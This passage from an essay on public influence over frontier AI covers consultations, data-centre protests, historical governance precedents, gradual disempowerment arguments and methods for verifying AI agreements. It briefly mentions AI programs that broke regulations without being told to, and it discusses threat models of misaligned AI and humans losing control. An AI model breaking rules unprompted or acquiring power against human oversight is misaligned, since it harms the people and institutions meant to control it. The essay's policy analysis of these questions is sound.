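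In 2024 Anthropic added only one principle inspired by the exercise to Claude's constitution, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and kept the rest of its own list. The exercise changed a decision, but Anthropic chose the question, judged the answers and could have ignored them all. Nobody asked the participants whether the company should build its next model, when it should release it, or who should check it. No legislature acted on the results, which were about how one company's chatbot should behave and so offered little for a legislature to adopt.

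A public consultation about laws would be more useful to legislators. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gives people background information, including examples of AI programs that broke regulations without being told to, before asking them about AI policy. This improves on an ordinary poll, but politicians are just as free to ignore the answers. To give citizens influence, a parliament would have to promise at least to reply publicly to their recommendations or to vote on them.

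### Protests and petitions

Protest works best when it targets an upcoming local decision. Campaigners held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states during one weekend in July 2026, and Data Center Watch counts 843 opposition groups. In Brighton, Colorado, hours of public comment persuaded the council to pause data centres for a year instead of the planned six months.

Petitions about frontier AI have changed less. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, but neither Congress nor any leading developer adopted the ban. The signatures may have made it easier for politicians and executives to talk about slowing down, as several did in 2026, but their effect is hard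 to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents.

### People in countries without a developer

Most of these channels are American because the main developers are. A Kenyan can't vote for or against Wiener, California's law doesn't require anyone to warn her government, and suing a company in San Francisco is expensive. She has no colleagues inside the laboratory to complain on her behalf. The permits that protect a neighbourhood in Virginia don't help her if her chatbot runs in a data centre abroad.

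People can hardly press their government to act on AI if they haven't heard of it, and awareness is lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. In the median high-income country surveyed by Pew, 50 per cent of adults had heard or read a lot about AI and 9 per cent nothing at all. In the median middle-income country, the figures were 27 and 28 per cent.

Many people in these countries trust their own government to regulate AI, although it has the least power over developers. In Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries, about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Across the 12 countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China to do so, 35 per cent trusted the United States and 34 per cent trusted the EU.

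Citizens of these countries have some influence. Finland has no frontier developer, but one of its regulators ordered a Google subsidiary to stop building two data centres until it completes an environmental assessment. Public anger in Australia has helped produce a promise of mandatory incident reporting. But both countries are rich democracies, and people who can't freely choose their government, or whose government fears losing access to AI, have much less influence.

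### Whether low influence is normal

One objection is that citizens have never had much influence over new technology. Nobody held a vote on the car, the smartphone or the internet, and people mostly shaped them afterwards, through purchases, lawsuits and safety laws. This is a fair description of model development, where citizens had no influence to lose.

Public influence over technology has not always been low. In 1978 Austrians voted in a referendum on whether to open the country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. A majority of 50.5 per cent voted no, and it never opened. People have often had a lot of influence over technologies that need a large, visible facility near their homes, including data centres. They have had much less over products that a company designs in private and sells everywhere, and AI models are more like these.

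Low influence also matters more when a technology could do damage that nobody can undo, because a later law would come too late. If a hiring tool discriminates, voters can still demand a law that protects future applicants, much as drivers eventually got seat belts. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Correcting a technology after it arrives may be good enough if they are wrong about the danger, but if they are right, citizens need influence before a release, and almost none of their current channels provide it.

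## Whether lost influence can be regained

People have usually brought new technologies under control only after living with them. The fourth step of the erosion argument is that this will not work for AI, because developers' decisions will be too hard to reverse by the time everyone can see their effects. Nobody can test that forecast directly, but earlier technologies show how long it took to bring them under control and how much lost influence this restored.

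### The view that strong rules need a crisis

Chesterman calls it a "harsh truth" that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026. They expect a durable international system only when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than cooperating.

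Only some crises lead to new international rules. In the 2008 financial crisis, all the large economies suffered at once, experts understood how bank failures spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Chatham House attributes the stricter banking rules that followed to these conditions. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its crisis response, but hardly any international rules followed, because no international body was responsible for such attacks. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people on official figures, yet governments blamed one another, and the pandemic agreement they later adopted leaves critical guidance non-binding or missing.

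The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 is the most encouraging precedent for AI. Within five months, states had agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, partly because they could already negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins are a fair test of the conditions in Chatham House's paper because they happened after it was published. They resemble WannaCry. Each harmed a single organisation, no international body was responsible for handling them, and China had no publicly known losses. Australia promised a national law, while world leaders signed appeals without legal force, which is roughly what the paper's theory would predict. But the theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any disaster that didn't lead to international rules was the wrong kind.

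In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) disputes the idea of a deadlock. He argues that many forums already cooperate on applying AI to shared problems without demanding identical rules, and that Western policymakers overlook them because they see only a race between the United States and China. Such cooperation could spread good practice in the use of AI, but it has not limited what developers build.

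Waiting for a crisis is also risky for the people who have the least influence now. Emergencies give a few officials unusual powers, and after the 2008 financial crisis rich countries wrote most of the new financial rules for everyone. A similar response to an AI disaster might restore the US government's control over developers but do little to restore the Kenyan government's control or the influence of voters in any country.

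### Nuclear energy, ozone and social media

| Technology | Who held power at the start | Starting point | Binding rules | Lag | Public control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | The US government | Atomic bombs, August 1945 | IAEA, July 1957 | 12 years | Partial; the arms race continued |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | Chemical companies | Scientific warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | Nearly complete; production ended by 2010 |
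| Social media | American platforms | Facebook's launch, 2004 | EU Digital Services Act, 2022 | 18 years | Partial, in some countries |

Nuclear scientists were asking for an international system as early as 1944, according to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes a March 1946 American proposal for an authority that would own all uranium and thorium mining and license peaceful nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, added sanctions that no state could veto. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953, and the IAEA dates its founding to 29 July 1957.

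The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes but does not own uranium mines. It was founded too late to prevent an arms race that produced well over 50,000 weapons. Some countries that received help with peaceful nuclear energy, including India and Pakistan, later built bombs. Starting earlier might not have helped, since the most ambitious plan was also the first to fail.

Two details of this history matter for AI. The 1946 plan assumed that uranium was rare enough to control, but by the 1950s it had proved abundant. For decades the Soviet Union resisted inspectors on its territory, until satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling let other countries monitor it from a distance.

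Companies such as DuPont held the power over CFCs. Industry rejected the scientific warning of 1974, but The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol* records that Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978. Kuthunur reports for History.com that 28 countries signed a framework convention on 22 March 1985, about a month before British scientists published their discovery of the hole in the ozone layer. The framework set no binding targets, but the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 did, even though DuPont was still telling Congress that year that there was no imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The Revelator reports that global CFC production ended by 2010.

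The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that late rules can restore public control. It also counts against the strict version of the crisis thesis, because although the ozone hole probably hurried governments into binding cuts, they had already agreed on how to negotiate them. But conditions were unusually good. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases and could sell substitutes, and a satellite picture of the ozone hole made the danger visible to everyone, whereas no such picture exists for the risks from frontier AI.

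Social media resembles AI more closely, because private American companies held the power and governments mostly left them alone. The nearest thing to a crisis was the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had collected the data of millions of Facebook users. The EU passed its Digital Services Act four years later, and in December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms. Regulators in both places can now punish some conduct, but the companies still largely decide what their users see. The Australian ban also came too late to help people who were teenagers in 2012.

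### What could make AI different

Economic dependence could make governments unwilling to use the powers they have. Chesterman thinks vast parts of the economy already depend on AI companies, while Chatham House still describes AI as a small part of the global economy. Both can be right, because investment is far ahead of use. A government that halted frontier development today would hurt builders, lenders, chipmakers and pension funds more than the businesses that use AI.

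Governments regulated banks more strictly after the 2008 financial crisis, even though they depended on them. Supervisors now score the largest banks by how much damage their failure would do, and a bank above a set score must hold more capital and accept closer supervision. Governments could apply similar rules to AI developers. But they had leverage over the banks because the banks had needed public money, which a prosperous AI industry doesn't. A crash in AI investment might give governments similar leverage, although they might then be more anxious to revive the companies than to restrain them.

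Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The Montreal Protocol could not recall CFCs already in the atmosphere either, but those eventually break down after decades, whereas people can copy a model file forever. Chatham House wants developers to build "kill switches" into AI systems, but these would do little against someone who can remove them from a private copy. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders repair the flaws it can find, but a model that can explain how to make a pathogen remains nearly as dangerous over time.

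AI could also speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. They quote a forecast that a century of technological progress within a decade "seems likely" without a collective decision to slow down. At that pace, a treaty that took 13 years, as the Montreal Protocol did, would arrive after 130 years' worth of progress. METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, which would leave more time to regulate their use than their invention.

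### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present the most pessimistic version of the fourth step in *Position*, a conference paper on "gradual disempowerment". They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover.

Institutions serve people partly because voters and customers can punish them, and partly because governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers and companies need workers. If AI does most of that work, institutions lose the second reason, and people also have less power to punish them. A general strike cannot stop an economy in which people do only 5 per cent of the work. AI-generated films, news and conversation could also shape what people want. Each loss makes the others worse, because people with less income have less say over the laws that might protect it.

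If this happened, rules that arrived late would not restore public control, because the citizens demanding them would have no bargaining power. There is little sign of this happening so far. Even call centres, which AI has clearly affected, employ only about 5 per cent fewer people than at their peak.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, AI researcher Tom Davidson raises several objections to the argument that people could gradually lose power to AI. He argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other assets, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and would be few enough to make a deal with one another. He also expects a gradual danger to leave time to respond. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require AI systems that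 do not pursue the goals people give them, or end with power in the hands of a small group. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is not very reassuring for most citizens. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control, nearly everyone else would have lost their influence, even though Davidson would be right that humanity as a whole had not. Taxes and property rights also protect ordinary people only as long as the state enforces them on their behalf, and whether it would do so is disputed.

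One of the paper's authors, commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, says that for him the disagreement depends on whether cooperation problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. Towns in an arms race might use AI diplomats to negotiate peace, or the diplomats might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. He isn't certain which would happen.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People in them slide towards catastrophe without strikes, protests or new political movements. The resistance to data centres in 2026 supports his objection. But residents won those fights through local governments that still answered to them, and the scenarios he criticises warn of a time when governments no longer do.

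Jedlička also points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Likewise, people who are sure nobody can control AI will not try to. Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar whose book Chesterman reviews, warns against this "epistemic and political pessimism", the assumption that AI's future is either too uncertain or too inevitable for decisions made today to matter. Chesterman agrees that the future is open but complains that Maas keeps writing about what "we" should do, when the governments and companies with the power to act have different interests.

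### What an agreement could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could probably check whether others were keeping an agreement on AI, given strong political support and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. The belief that such checks are impossible is a common reason for pessimism. Most of the verification methods still need years of research, but inspectors with enough access can often do the same job. The table draws mainly on their paper.

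| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Usable now, but needs many staff |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Whether they go to monitored sites | Feasible, because few companies make them |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | Roughly where the chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering |
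| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a large model together | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether a data centre did what it reported | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| A secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing, without revealing secrets | Needs development; in 2024, under two years for one version |
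| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Almost anything, including secret projects | Usable as soon as laws protect them |

The timing method relies on the speed of light. A chip that answers a server within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. But if someone copies the secret key that identifies a chip, another computer can answer in the chip's place.

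*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but it quotes an earlier judgement that the strictest audits, which take chips apart and monitor sites continuously to look for active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that hidden chips are the hardest part of tracking AI chips. New ones are easier to track because one Dutch company makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of those chips. But the world already has about 20 million AI chips, and the paper estimates that around a million of them may have no known owner.

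Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by its cooling equipment. In one test, a program found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, about as much as such a site uses, but missed all four smaller ones. Small groups of chips may be harder to find, since a hundred fit into a shipping container.

Whether small hidden sites matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a fixed number of computing operations: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

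| Hidden chips | Visibility if nobody disguises the site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | High | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly easy to police because only an enormous site could break it within a year, but a limit of 10²⁴ would be very hard to police because a building that looks like a small hospital could break it in a month. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs, so a safe limit will have to fall over time. Chips could therefore stop seeming controllable, as uranium did in the decade after 1946. Disguise also makes sites harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of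 up to 100,000 chips.

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the two-country game, a penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch cheating more than half the time, and a penalty of 10 is enough if they catch it just over one time in ten. No proposal will work unless governments also agree on what should follow a violation, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover.

AI research is harder to check than training because it needs relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers, international search warrants, and monitoring of published papers, which the IAEA already does for nuclear science. A judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve the warrants.

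Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home. China's objection applies less to some methods, such as limiting the data flow between chips, which inspectors can do without seeing any code or weights.

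### What has to be ready beforehand

Some of these preparations take years, so governments can't leave them until a crisis. Scher and Thiergart list secure processors, data centres that rival states trust, a system for tracking chips, and protection of model weights against theft among their early priorities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some methods through export controls, since the United States already wants to know where its chips end up. That would give engineers practice, but Chinese officials may be slow to trust methods that Washington first used against Chinese companies.

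Other preparations need no new technology. Negotiators can draft a treaty before states are willing to sign it. Chatham House cites an American-led amendment extending the Montreal Protocol to another group of gases, which was ready years before states adopted it in 2016. A draft on AI could set out who inspects, what counts as a violation and which events activate the rules, and governments could discuss it at the Geneva summit in 2027. Chatham House also recommends emergency contacts between rival governments, a formal role for AI safety institutes in a crisis, and national emergency powers with judicial limits.

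A treaty drafted before an emergency would matter to citizens as well as diplomats, because parliaments could debate it and voters could object while there was still time to change it. Without a draft, a few officials would decide what to sign during the emergency, probably within days.
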